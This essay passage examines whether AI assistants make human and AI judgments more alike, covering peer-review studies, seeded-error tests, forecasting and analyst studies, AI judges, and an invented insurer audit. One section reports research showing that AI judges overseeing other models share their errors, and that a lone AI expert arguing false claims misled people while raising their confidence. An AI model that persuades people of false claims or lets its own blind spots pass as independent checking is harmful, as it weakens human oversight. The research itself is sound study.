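Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores from the real ICLR reviews predicted which papers the conference accepted. In random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. They present this gap as a practical drawback of monoculture.

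But human scores help determine which papers are accepted, so they would predict acceptance even if they were no better at identifying good work. The committee also saw the AI-generated reviews but may have given them less weight. An average is also steadier when it includes more reviews, and the number of each kind varied from paper to paper. Among papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, the figures were 80% and 75%, so the gap shrank by more than half.

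### Rating criticisms one by one

Two reviews can make different points in similar language, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared the points themselves in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. (This is a different team from Kim, Garg and colleagues, who studied hiring.) They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose reviews were public, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the manuscripts that the human reviewers had seen. The models could open the supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the sites that host the published versions.

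The researchers split each review into separate criticisms, 2,960 in all. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
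| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human but fewer trivial points, and it scored higher on the combined measure. The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human on that measure.

These percentages favour short reviews. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms and had to put the most important first, while human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and included more minor points. The limit probably helped the AI reviewers because the measure is the share of criticisms that are good, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. In absolute numbers, the top-rated humans received about twice as many ratings that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did (544 against 259). The raters could also tell which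 reviews came from AI, and when two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Kim and colleagues measured how often reviewers made the same point by having a language model compare 65,704 pairs of criticisms. They first checked the model against 164 pairs with known labels. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Criticisms matched in 20.9% of pairs from two different AI models, 3.4% of pairs from two different humans, and 5.1% of pairs from an AI model and a human.

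The match rate was six times as high for AI pairs as for human pairs partly because the AI reviews listed fewer criticisms. If two reviewers each make four criticisms and agree on all of them, 4 of the 16 possible pairs of criticisms match, or 25%. If they each make nine and again agree on all of them, only 9 of 81 pairs match, or 11%.

The researchers also adjusted the rates for mistakes by the language model that did the matching. Before the adjustment, the human rate was 6.0% and the AI rate was 20.7%, about three and a half times as high. The adjustment lowers the human rate so much because false matches make up a large share of the few human matches. But the 164 pairs used to estimate the model's mistakes included no pairs of human criticisms, so the adjusted human rate is less certain than it looks (the 95% interval runs from 0 to 7.7%).

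### One AI reviewer or three

Editors care about how many different points a panel raises. Kim and colleagues used the 53 papers that had three human and three AI reviews to calculate what feedback authors would have received from different panels. In the table, a criticism is "unique" if no other reviewer on the panel made it.

| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Unique | Unique and passed all three tests |
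|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI did not reduce the number of good, unique criticisms, but replacing all three cut it by more than half. Short lists do not fully explain the overlap among AI reviewers. Only 24% of the AI panel's criticisms were unique, compared with 45% of the human panel's, even though the human reviewers' longer lists gave them more chances to repeat one another.

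A single AI reviewer helps because it notices different things than human reviewers do. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. For example, GPT-5.2 opened the code behind a physics paper and used it to show that an equation in the text was ambiguous. The expert who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code takes too long to do regularly.

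A second AI reviewer adds less than the first, because many of its points repeat the first one's. For example, three human reviewers might raise points A and B, C and D, and E and F, for a total of six. If an AI reviewer that raises X and Y replaces the third human, the panel still raises six points, two of them new. If AI reviewers replace all three humans and raise X and Y, X and Y, and X and Z, the panel raises only three points.

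Kim and colleagues say the all-AI panel raised only 3.1 distinct issues per paper, but that figure excludes every issue that more than one model raised. If each shared issue came from two or three reviewers, the AI panel raised between six and eight different issues and the human panel between sixteen and nineteen. The AI panel would then cover less than half as many issues as the human panel, partly because each review was limited to five criticisms. Three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the places in a paper that humans criticized, but made only 46% of the criticisms that humans made. An editor who checked only which sections the reviewers had discussed would miss most of that loss.

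These calculations cover one paper at a time. If every panel at a conference includes the same AI reviewer, each panel may hear new points while all the panels share that reviewer's mistakes. The experts complained most often that AI reviewers ignored the norms of a field. For instance, Claude criticized an ecology paper because its models explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity, and the expert replied that 36% was impressive for ecology. An AI reviewer with unrealistic standards could mark down every ecology paper if it were on every panel, whereas a human reviewer with the same standards can hurt only a few. Cortes and Lawrence wanted to avoid this kind of consistent error.

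AAAI, a large AI conference, provided an AI-generated review alongside the human ones for each of the 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including raising points that nobody had considered, but thought them more likely to overemphasize minor issues and contain technical errors.

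The survey is consistent with the finding that one AI reviewer can broaden a panel's range of judgments. But it is a poor way to detect narrowing across panels, since authors see only the reviews of their own papers and can't tell whether hundreds of others received the same criticism. The conference also had no comparable papers without an AI review, because every main-track submission got one.

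### Human reviews written with AI help

Most organizations are more interested in how people decide with an assistant's help than in reviews that AI writes alone, but there is much less evidence about assisted decisions. The ICLR comparison grouped AI-assisted reviews with unaided ones, so it doesn't show whether assisted reviews were more alike than unaided ones, or how close they came to fully AI-generated ones.

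Reviewers who work unaided are also becoming hard to find. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers, over half of whom had used AI while reviewing, sometimes against the rules. In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, used watermarked files to catch reviewers who had promised not to use language models but did. It flagged about 1% of all reviews.

A randomized trial at ICLR 2025 came closer to testing AI help. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews and encouraged reviewers to make their criticisms more specific and useful. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received this feedback updated their reviews. Kim and colleagues add that the feedback can make reviews more informative.

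Improving individual reviews could make them more or less alike. Advice to be specific may lead reviewers to spell out concerns they would otherwise have left vague, which would widen the range of points. It may also lead them all to add the same points, which would narrow the range. An analyst could use the trial's data to compare pairs of reviews of the same paper with and without feedback, but any effect would be hard to detect. If 27% of reviewers independently update their reviews, both reviews change in only 7% of the pairs that receive feedback.

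An experiment at NeurIPS 2026, described by Baumann and colleagues, is better suited to the question. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. Senior reviewers then assess the quality of the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organizers could also measure narrowing by comparing the variance of initial scores and the number of different criticisms across conditions.

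That comparison requires at least two reviewers of the same paper in the same condition. If each reviewer is equally likely to be assigned to any of the three conditions, only one pair in nine will consist of two unaided reviewers. Assigning all of a paper's reviewers to the same condition would make every pair usable, but some reviewers would then have to use AI for some papers and not for others.

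## Testing whether narrowing weakens error correction and oversight

An experiment like the one at NeurIPS could show that reviewers who use AI raise a narrower range of criticisms, but not whether the conference then accepts more flawed papers. The worry about narrowing is that colleagues who consult the same assistant will make the same errors, so fewer of them will disagree when one is wrong, and mistakes that someone would once have questioned will get through.

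Each step in the causal chain from using an assistant to weaker error correction and oversight can fail to happen. Colleagues may ask the assistant different questions or overrule it. They may share more of their errors but make so few that the group still gains. They may disagree less because they have fewer mistakes to argue about. An auditor may catch what a whole committee missed. Evidence that people's work has become more alike is therefore relevant only to the start of the chain.

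### Three tests

An organization can test whether narrowing weakens error correction and oversight with a shared-case panel in which some people have the assistant and others don't. The first test measures the accuracy of the pooled judgment. On cases with known answers, the analyst combines people's judgments as the organization normally does, by averaging or voting, and compares the group's error with and without the assistant. The analyst should also report the members' average error because, by the group error identity, an assistant can reduce it while increasing the group's error.

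The second test uses seeded errors, which are known mistakes that the organization plants. Say three reviewers check a budget and each catches 40% of its errors. If they catch errors independently, all three miss a given error about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so together they catch about 78%. If they all catch the same errors, together they catch only 40%.

| Situation | Each reviewer catches | Three reviewers together catch |
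|---|---|---|
| No assistant, independent reviewers | 40% | 78% |
| Reviewers check less carefully but stay independent | 20% | 49% |
| Reviewers catch as many errors as before, but all the same ones | 40% | 40% |
| An assistant points everyone to the same errors | 60% | 60% |

Over-reliance and loss of independence are different problems. Reviewers who trust the assistant too much and check less carefully do worse individually, as in the second row. In the third row no reviewer has become worse, and in the last row every reviewer has improved, yet both panels catch fewer errors than the original panel. A study that tests reviewers one at a time would not detect the losses in those two rows.

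Reviewers also tend to catch the same errors because some errors are easier to spot. If each reviewer catches 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, each reviewer still catches 40% on average. But three independent reviewers together catch 62% of the errors, not the 78% they would catch if every error were equally easy to spot. A figure below 78% therefore doesn't prove that reviewers share a source of error, and the organization has to compare it with the figure for reviewers who had no assistant. Because a reviewer can catch every error by flagging every line, the organization should also count false alarms.

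Some of the seeded errors should be in the cases, to test whether people still notice what the assistant leaves out, and others in the assistant's advice, to test whether they notice when it is wrong. Detecting a fall from 78% to 60% in the rate at which panels catch an error takes about 100 independent panel readings in each arm. The organization doesn't have to convene that many panels, because the analyst can form 56 different trios from eight people who worked separately. Because these trios overlap, the margin of error has to be calculated by resampling the people rather than the trios.

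The third test is whether disagreement still signals that a case is difficult. Many chairs look closer when reviewers split and move on when they agree, which works well if the reviewers are independent. In the table below, three reviewers give yes-or-no verdicts and are each right 70% of the time. In the right-hand column, they share an assistant that is also right 70% of the time, and all three adopt its answer on half of the cases.

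| | Judging alone | Sharing an assistant on half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right when all three agree | 93% | 76% |
| Majority right when they split | 70% | 70% |
| Share of wrong majority verdicts that come with a split | 88% | 37% |

Before the panel shared an assistant, a chair who re-examined every split decision would have reviewed 88% of the panel's mistakes. With the shared assistant, the chair would review only 37%, because most of the mistakes are now unanimous. Unanimous mistakes rise from about 3 to 16 per hundred cases, so even a modest panel could reveal the change. For numerical scores, the analyst can check whether the group's error is still larger in cases where the scores are further apart.

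The same warning applies to larger panels. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that the majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is correct in 93.8% of cases overall but in only 84.5% of those where they split 8 to 6. They also cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. A chair may therefore fail to discount a unanimous judgment from panelists who used the same assistant.

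### Pooled forecasts

The most direct test of pooled accuracy dates from November 2023 and used models that are now outdated. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts by 991 people recruited online. Each person answered six questions about the end of 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo instructed to reason like a "superforecaster", someone with an exceptional forecasting record. A second group could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The comparison group had a weaker chatbot that would not make forecasts.

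Individual errors were 24% smaller with the careful assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. The biased assistant reduced errors more because of a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people answered far too low, possibly because they confused the computing power with the price of a bitcoin, and the biased assistant pushed answers up. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without that question. The table gives errors on their standardized scale, where lower is better.

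| Group | Individuals, six questions | Crowd, six questions | Individuals, without Bitcoin | Crowd, without Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker chatbot | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Schoenegger and colleagues reasonably conclude that the assistants did not consistently reduce the crowd's accuracy. But the last two columns show that, without the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error even though it made individuals more accurate on average. The suggestion of 115 days had the same effect on the five colleagues estimating a project's length. The researchers decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data, so someone should repeat this comparison before anyone relies on it.

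The crowd figures are also ambiguous. The paper introduces them as the accuracy of the median forecast, but its description of the calculation suggests that they may be the median of individual errors. If one forecast is 10 too high and another is 10 too low, the median absolute error is 10, even though the midpoint of the two forecasts is exactly right. A median of individual errors therefore can't show whether errors cancel, which is a main reason to pool forecasts. The paper also doesn't report how far apart the forecasts were or how strongly their errors correlated, so it can't show whether the assistants narrowed the range of forecasts.

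An organization could repeat the experiment with a current assistant, which would be far more capable and, unlike the one tested, could search for recent information. The organization should include a group with no chatbot, calculate the error of the pooled forecast directly, and use many more than six questions, since one odd question reversed the ranking in the original experiment.

### Why did FactSet users become less accurate?

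Stock analysts provide a natural test because several of them already forecast the same company's earnings. In December 2023 the financial-data company FactSet launched Mercury, an AI platform that lets analysts question its databases in ordinary language. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, examined 46,853 forecasts that analysts in the United States issued between January 2022 and October 2024. They compared how reports that cited FactSet changed after the launch with how other reports changed. (A citation shows that an analyst used FactSet's data, but not that the analyst used Mercury.)

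After the launch, reports citing FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods than otherwise expected. They were also more likely to appear within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company.

Xue and colleagues attribute the loss to limited attention. The additional material contained more conflicting signals, which the analysts had to check and reconcile. The loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised several companies' forecasts on the same day. The researchers also trained a machine-learning model to predict earnings from the signals in the reports, company fundamentals and recent consensus forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall after the launch, so the information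 itself had probably not become worse.

This explanation doesn't depend on analysts becoming more alike, and the accuracy measure could hardly show it if they had. The measure takes the median error of analysts who recently covered the company, subtracts the analyst's own error, and divides the result by the standard deviation of all their errors. If Mercury led every analyst to overestimate a company's earnings by ten cents, the median error and the analyst's own error would rise together and the measure would stay the same. Narrowing could also exaggerate a loss of accuracy. An analyst whose error is two cents larger than the median scores −0.20 if the standard deviation is ten cents, and −0.25 if it shrinks to eight. But the researchers got similar results with other accuracy measures, including one that divides the error by the share price, so a smaller standard deviation can't fully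 explain the loss.

The study is therefore evidence of overload in individual analysts, but whether shared errors lead to missed mistakes remains untested. A researcher could test this with the same records by calculating the error of the average forecast and the spread of the forecasts for each company, then checking whether both changed more where a larger share of analysts cited FactSet.

Even the effect on individuals may depend on the tool. *AI-powered Analysts* finds that analysts at brokerages with greater AI integration make more accurate forecasts, partly because AI reduces the harm from decision fatigue. Xue and colleagues found the opposite among busy analysts. A tool that takes over routine work might relieve a tired analyst, while one that retrieves more evidence gives the analyst more to read. Neither study tested that difference.

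### Correcting judgments through debate

Shared errors do less damage if a group has a good way to correct them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

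The team wrote 100 pairs of true and false claims about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. They recruited 507 people for several versions of the experiment and arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the topic. Each person chose a claim, read an exchange in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, and chose again.

Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI expert argued for one of the claims and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. An office assistant that gives everyone the same answer is more like this lone expert than a debate. It should do less harm, however, because the researchers made the expert defend the false claim half the time.

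The researchers also combined people's judgments. Majority voting was correct 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards, while voting weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of that gain came from the debates. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so voting added only one to four percentage points. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

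These results suggest that people can recover from a mistaken starting point if they see a serious case for the other side. They don't show how well groups recover when their members got the mistake from the same assistant, because Carro and colleagues did not vary how the human judges had formed their beliefs. An organization could test this by giving a panel wrong advice on a few past cases and then showing some of its members an opposing argument.

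### Do people catch an assistant's mistakes?

Dell'Acqua, lead author of the Procter & Gamble experiment, reports an earlier experiment with 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter decided which of 44 applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international skills survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each decision had a correct answer. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate theirs was.

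Recruiters followed the advice of the 85% accurate algorithm 74% of the time and that of the 75% accurate algorithm 53% of the time. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm also worked harder, spending nine or ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI, who took about 20 seconds. They scored about 0.2 points higher than recruiters with the stronger algorithm on a ten-point measure that combined correctness with confidence (p = 0.05). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often their decisions were correct (p = 0.51).

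Recruiters using an algorithm that was 85% accurate made the right decision only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all of its advice. Dell'Acqua concludes that good advice can make people less attentive. The recruiters presumably did miss some of the algorithm's mistakes, but they must also have overruled it many times when it was right. Telling them to challenge it more often could therefore make their decisions worse.

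The experiment studied individual effort and didn't combine recruiters' decisions in panels. An individual's success at catching mistakes doesn't show whether colleagues miss the same ones. But the algorithm's mistakes work like seeded errors, so if several recruiters in each group judged the same applicants, a researcher could form trios from the existing data and count how many of those mistakes at least one member overruled.

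Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, planted errors in documents that they gave managers to review. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 813 completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents. The documents were identical across groups, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

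Across all managers, the label made no significant difference. But 23% of those surveyed worked for organizations that already listed AI agents on their organizational or workflow charts. In that group, managers who believed an AI employee had drafted the documents scored 16% lower at finding errors than those who believed they had used an AI tool. The score combines the share of errors that a manager flagged with the share of flags that were correct. These managers also accepted less responsibility for the documents and assigned more to the AI system. If the group made up the same 23% of managers in the experiment, this result comes from about 190 people divided among three labels, so the size of the effect is uncertain. And because every manager saw some label, the experiment doesn't show whether people check AI-drafted work less carefully than they checked work before they had AI.

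The same managers asked for additional review more often, an increase of 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. That could make up for their weaker checking, but only if the next reviewer catches errors they missed. If a second reviewer also catches 40% of errors, independently of the first, the two together catch 64%. If both rely on the same assistant and catch the same errors, the total is still 40% after two reviews.

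### Saying "I don't know"

People also protect a group from mistakes by declining to judge. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. Each experiment asked six questions about minor visual details in films, and participants could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that their AI model almost always got wrong, so anyone who deferred to it would usually be wrong.

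In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the conditions in which people were not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. The advice had therefore replaced some correct answers, as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have declined. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

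The other three experiments tested whether money would help by giving some participants ten cents for each correct answer and taking away ten cents for each wrong one. When these participants could choose whether to see the AI's advice, they asked for it less often and were right more often, but they still declined to answer only 2% to 8% of the time. People with the same incentives but no AI declined 21% to 41% of the time. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared without being requested.

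These effects are large, but the advice was nearly always wrong. Nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much, and in that case answering more often might be sensible. Marcoccia and colleagues recorded whether each person declined to answer, answered correctly and felt confident, but not how often two people gave the same wrong answer. In most of the experiments, a person who saw advice got one of three recorded answers at random, so even people who copied the advice would not all have agreed.

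Individual over-reliance alone can nevertheless weaken the third test. If three colleagues each say "I don't know" on 36% of hard questions, independently of one another, a manager hears it from at least one of them 74% of the time. If each says it on only 6%, that falls to 17%. The manager loses most of the warnings even though the colleagues are as independent as before. An organization that runs the third test should therefore let people decline to judge and count how often they do.

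### Separating over-reliance from lost independence

A single experiment can measure both problems by varying whether reviewers get wrong advice on the same cases. For example, three reviewers could judge the same thirty past cases, each getting wrong advice on six. Those six would be the same for all three reviewers in one arm and a different six for each reviewer in the other. This example assumes that a reviewer accepts wrong advice 70% of the time and decides correctly whenever the advice is right.

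| | Wrong advice on the same six cases | Wrong advice on different cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by each reviewer | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wrong verdicts by majority vote | 4.7 | 0 |

Reviewers in both arms are equally likely to follow wrong advice, so any difference between the panels comes from whether their members get it on the same cases. Two colleagues always outvote a misled reviewer when the wrong advice falls on different cases, but a panel whose members are all given wrong advice on the same case does slightly worse than a single reviewer would. The difference would be smaller with real reviewers, who also make mistakes of their own. A third arm without advice would show how much of the individual error comes from the assistant.

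None of the experiments with recruiters, managers or film questions included this comparison. The experiments do provide good evidence that people often miss an assistant's mistakes, which is one condition for shared errors to go uncorrected. Whether colleagues miss the same mistakes depends on how they decide when to overrule the assistant. If three reviewers each reject a piece of wrong advice 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least one of them rejects it 66% of the time. But if all three reject only advice that looks implausible, they will all accept the same convincing mistakes.

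### When one AI model checks another

Researchers have measured shared errors much more directly among AI judges, which are models that check or grade other models' work. Suppose an assistant makes 200 mistakes and a second model reviews its work. If the second model misses 10% of them for unrelated reasons, 20 go undetected. If it would have made half of the mistakes itself, it misses those 100 and 10% of the other 100, so 110 go undetected.

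Kim and colleagues, who also tested language models on résumés, found this effect when they used models to grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A grading model marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have chosen that answer itself, so it overrated models that were less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models because it could not give them credit for questions it got wrong.

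Using better models may not reduce shared errors. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' errors are after accounting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The researchers warn that as models' mistakes become harder to spot, people may defer more to AI oversight even though the models increasingly make the same mistakes.

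Newer results support the same conclusion. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only when the analysis ignored shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provides about two effective votes. By the formula for the effective number of judgments, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones.

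Changing the type of judge may not help much to catch errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of this overlap may come from faulty reference answers, since the human raters who supplied them disagreed with one another.

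Discussion among AI judges can also reduce accuracy. Carro and colleagues set up panels in which every judge was the same model, but instructions gave some judges a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three, judges in the minority dropped a correct answer 25.8% of the time during discussion, but dropped a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so they can't say which helped.

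The danger to an organization is greatest when its staff, its assistant and its automated checker all miss the same errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes how this could happen with clinical text. A judge built on a GPT model may give high scores to text from another GPT model because neither can reliably recognize certain errors. A doctor who trusts both the text and its score is then relying on a check that isn't independent.

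When an organization seeds errors to test its review process, mistakes the assistant has actually made are better than ones staff invent. A second model may catch nearly all the invented errors and still miss those the assistant makes in practice. To collect real mistakes, the organization can run the assistant on past cases with known answers, keep the ones the assistant gets wrong, and give those to both the human reviewers and the automated checker. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

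## A worked audit of one organization

The insurer in this section and its results are invented, but its situation is common. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance regulator, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) adds that 64% of the uses were internal, a category that includes decision support. An insurer at that stage can still assign access by lottery, which it can't do once everyone has the tool.

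An insurer employs sixteen claims assessors, who estimate what each claim will cost. It's considering an AI assistant that reads the claim file and suggests a figure. It gives the assistant to eight randomly chosen assessors and has all sixteen estimate the cost of the same forty closed claims, whose true costs it knows.

### Before anyone gets access

The insurer begins with a written plan to test whether six months of access brings assessors' estimates of the same claim closer together. The main measure is the within-case standard deviation, the second is shared error, and everything else is exploratory. The insurer expresses errors as percentages of the true cost so that a few large claims don't dominate, and caps them at 50% in either direction so that one estimate with an extra zero can't distort the results.

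Next, the managers who will receive the results commit to accepting them. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which summarizes a procedure from the book *Noise*, recommends getting this commitment in advance and asking managers how much disagreement they expect. They will probably guess too low. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, 828 executives expected expert judgments to vary by 10% (their median answer), but an audit of a real insurer found a median difference of 43% between adjusters assessing identical claims. (The invented assessors are much more consistent, with a median difference of about 11%.)

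The insurer then draws 120 closed claims at random, within bands of size and type, and divides them into three sets of forty. It uses only claims whose final cost came from repair invoices, because a payout settled by an assessor's judgment would be just another estimate. It also removes the original assessor's first estimate from each file, since all sixteen assessors might anchor on it.

Even invoices can be wrong or incomplete, and a wrong reference answer looks like an error that everyone shares. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that a check of the answer key flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled. At that rate, about two of the forty claims would need a second look. Both groups judge the same claims, so any remaining mistakes should affect them about equally.

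With closed claims, the assistant may also be able to look up the payout in the company's records. The insurer blocks access to those records, runs the assistant on all 120 claims, and replaces any claim whose final cost the assistant reproduces to the penny. It shouldn't replace claims merely because the assistant came close. When Spiro excluded forecasting questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, GPT-4o's average squared error rose from 0.183 to 0.242. Some of that rise may come from removing leaked answers, but some comes from discarding questions because the models got them right.

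### What the insurer tells its staff

*Noise Audit* advises against telling participants they are in a noise audit and suggests calling it a "decision making study". A neutral name is fine, but the insurer also plans to log when assessors use the assistant, and it shouldn't hide that. According to Manchester Law Society's *ICO publishes guidance to ensure lawful monitoring in the workplace* (2023), the British data-protection regulator expects employers to tell workers the nature and extent of any monitoring and the reasons for it, use the least intrusive means, and keep only relevant information. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights, employers must first carry out an impact assessment.

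The insurer therefore logs only whether an assessor opened the assistant for a panel claim, when, and what figure it suggested. Assessors answer under a code rather than anonymously, because the analyst has to link each person's estimates across claims and rounds. Someone outside the claims department holds the list of names. Workers can ask to see the information an employer has collected about them, so the insurer needs that list until the audit ends.

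Managers receive results for groups only. Each group has eight people, so managers could easily identify individuals from a chart of their averages, even without names. The insurer also promises in writing not to use the results in appraisals. Without that promise, assessors might give the estimates they expect from their colleagues, which would narrow the range before the assistant had any effect.

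### Three rounds

All sixteen assessors judge the first set of forty claims before the lottery, when nobody yet knows which group they will be in. They judge the second set three months after access begins and the third after six months. At ten minutes per claim, each round takes each assessor most of a working day, so the audit takes about 48 assessor-days.

Assessors work in separate rooms on the same day and record a figure and their main reasons for each claim. In an interview with UBS, Kahneman explained why judges should be kept apart by comparing them to witnesses to a crime, who shouldn't talk to one another beforehand. Each assessor also gets the claims in a different random order. If they all used the same order, they would all be tired by the same last ten claims and might make similar mistakes on them.

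The eight with access may use the assistant as they would at work. If the log shows they opened it for only four of the forty claims, the insurer could learn little about the assistant from finding no difference. The insurer also has the vendor freeze the assistant's version, and uses an anonymous survey to ask the comparison group whether they used another chatbot.

### The results after six months

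Each assessor's error on a claim has two parts. The shared part is the average error that the group tends to make on that claim, perhaps because the file omits something important. The individual part is how far the assessor's error lies from that average. The audit found the following:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of individual error | 144 | 92.16 |
| Variance of shared error | 36 | 64 |
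| Within-case standard deviation | 12 | 9.6 |
| Typical error of one assessor | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Error correlation | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Effective number of judgments | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Typical error of the average of eight | 7.3 | 8.7 |

The remaining rows are calculated from the first two. The within-case standard deviation is the square root of the individual variance, so it falls by one fifth, from 12% of a claim's cost to 9.6%. One assessor's squared error is the sum of the two variances, which is 180 without the assistant and 156.16 with it. The typical error is the square root of that sum, or 13.4% without the assistant and 12.5% with it. The error correlation is the shared variance divided by the same sum. For a group of eight, this correlation gives an effective number of 3.3 without the assistant and 2.1 with it.

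Averaging the estimates of k assessors reduces only the individual part:

squared error of the average = shared variance + individual variance / k

For eight assessors, this comes to 36 + 18 = 54 without the assistant and 64 + 11.52 = 75.52 with it. The typical error of the average therefore rises from 7.3% to 8.7%, even though individual assessors have become more accurate. Using the median instead of the mean wouldn't remove the shared error. As Fortuna and Bertalanič point out, if everyone's estimate of a claim is 10% too high, any rule whose result scales with the estimates will also give a result that is 10% too high.

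Neither variance measures an error that is the same on every claim, so the analyst also reports each group's average error. In the invented audit, the average error was close to zero in both groups.

An error correlation of 0.20 without an assistant is ordinary. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, Keck and Tang (2020) had 152 people date forty historical events. The average error correlation between randomly chosen pairs was 0.07 among people told to rely on intuition, 0.18 among those told to think analytically, and 0.16 among those given no instructions. At the other extreme, Fortuna and Bertalanič collected repeated answers to 529 estimation questions from each of 15 language models. For a typical model, the shared part made up about 91% of the variance, and averaging thirty of its answers reduced the error by only 1.7%. The assisted assessors' shared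 part is 41%, so they are far from behaving like copies of one model.

### Estimating shared error from the data

Nobody observes shared error directly. The analyst starts by averaging the eight assessors' errors on each claim, which gives forty case averages per group. The variance of these averages overstates shared error, because eight people's individual errors don't cancel completely. The correction is:

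variance of shared error = variance of case averages − within-case variance / k

Without the assistant, the case averages have a variance of 54, and subtracting a correction of 144/8 = 18 leaves 36. With the assistant, the variance is 75.52, and subtracting 92.16/8 = 11.52 leaves 64. Shared error therefore rose by 78%, but without the correction it would appear to have risen by only 40%.

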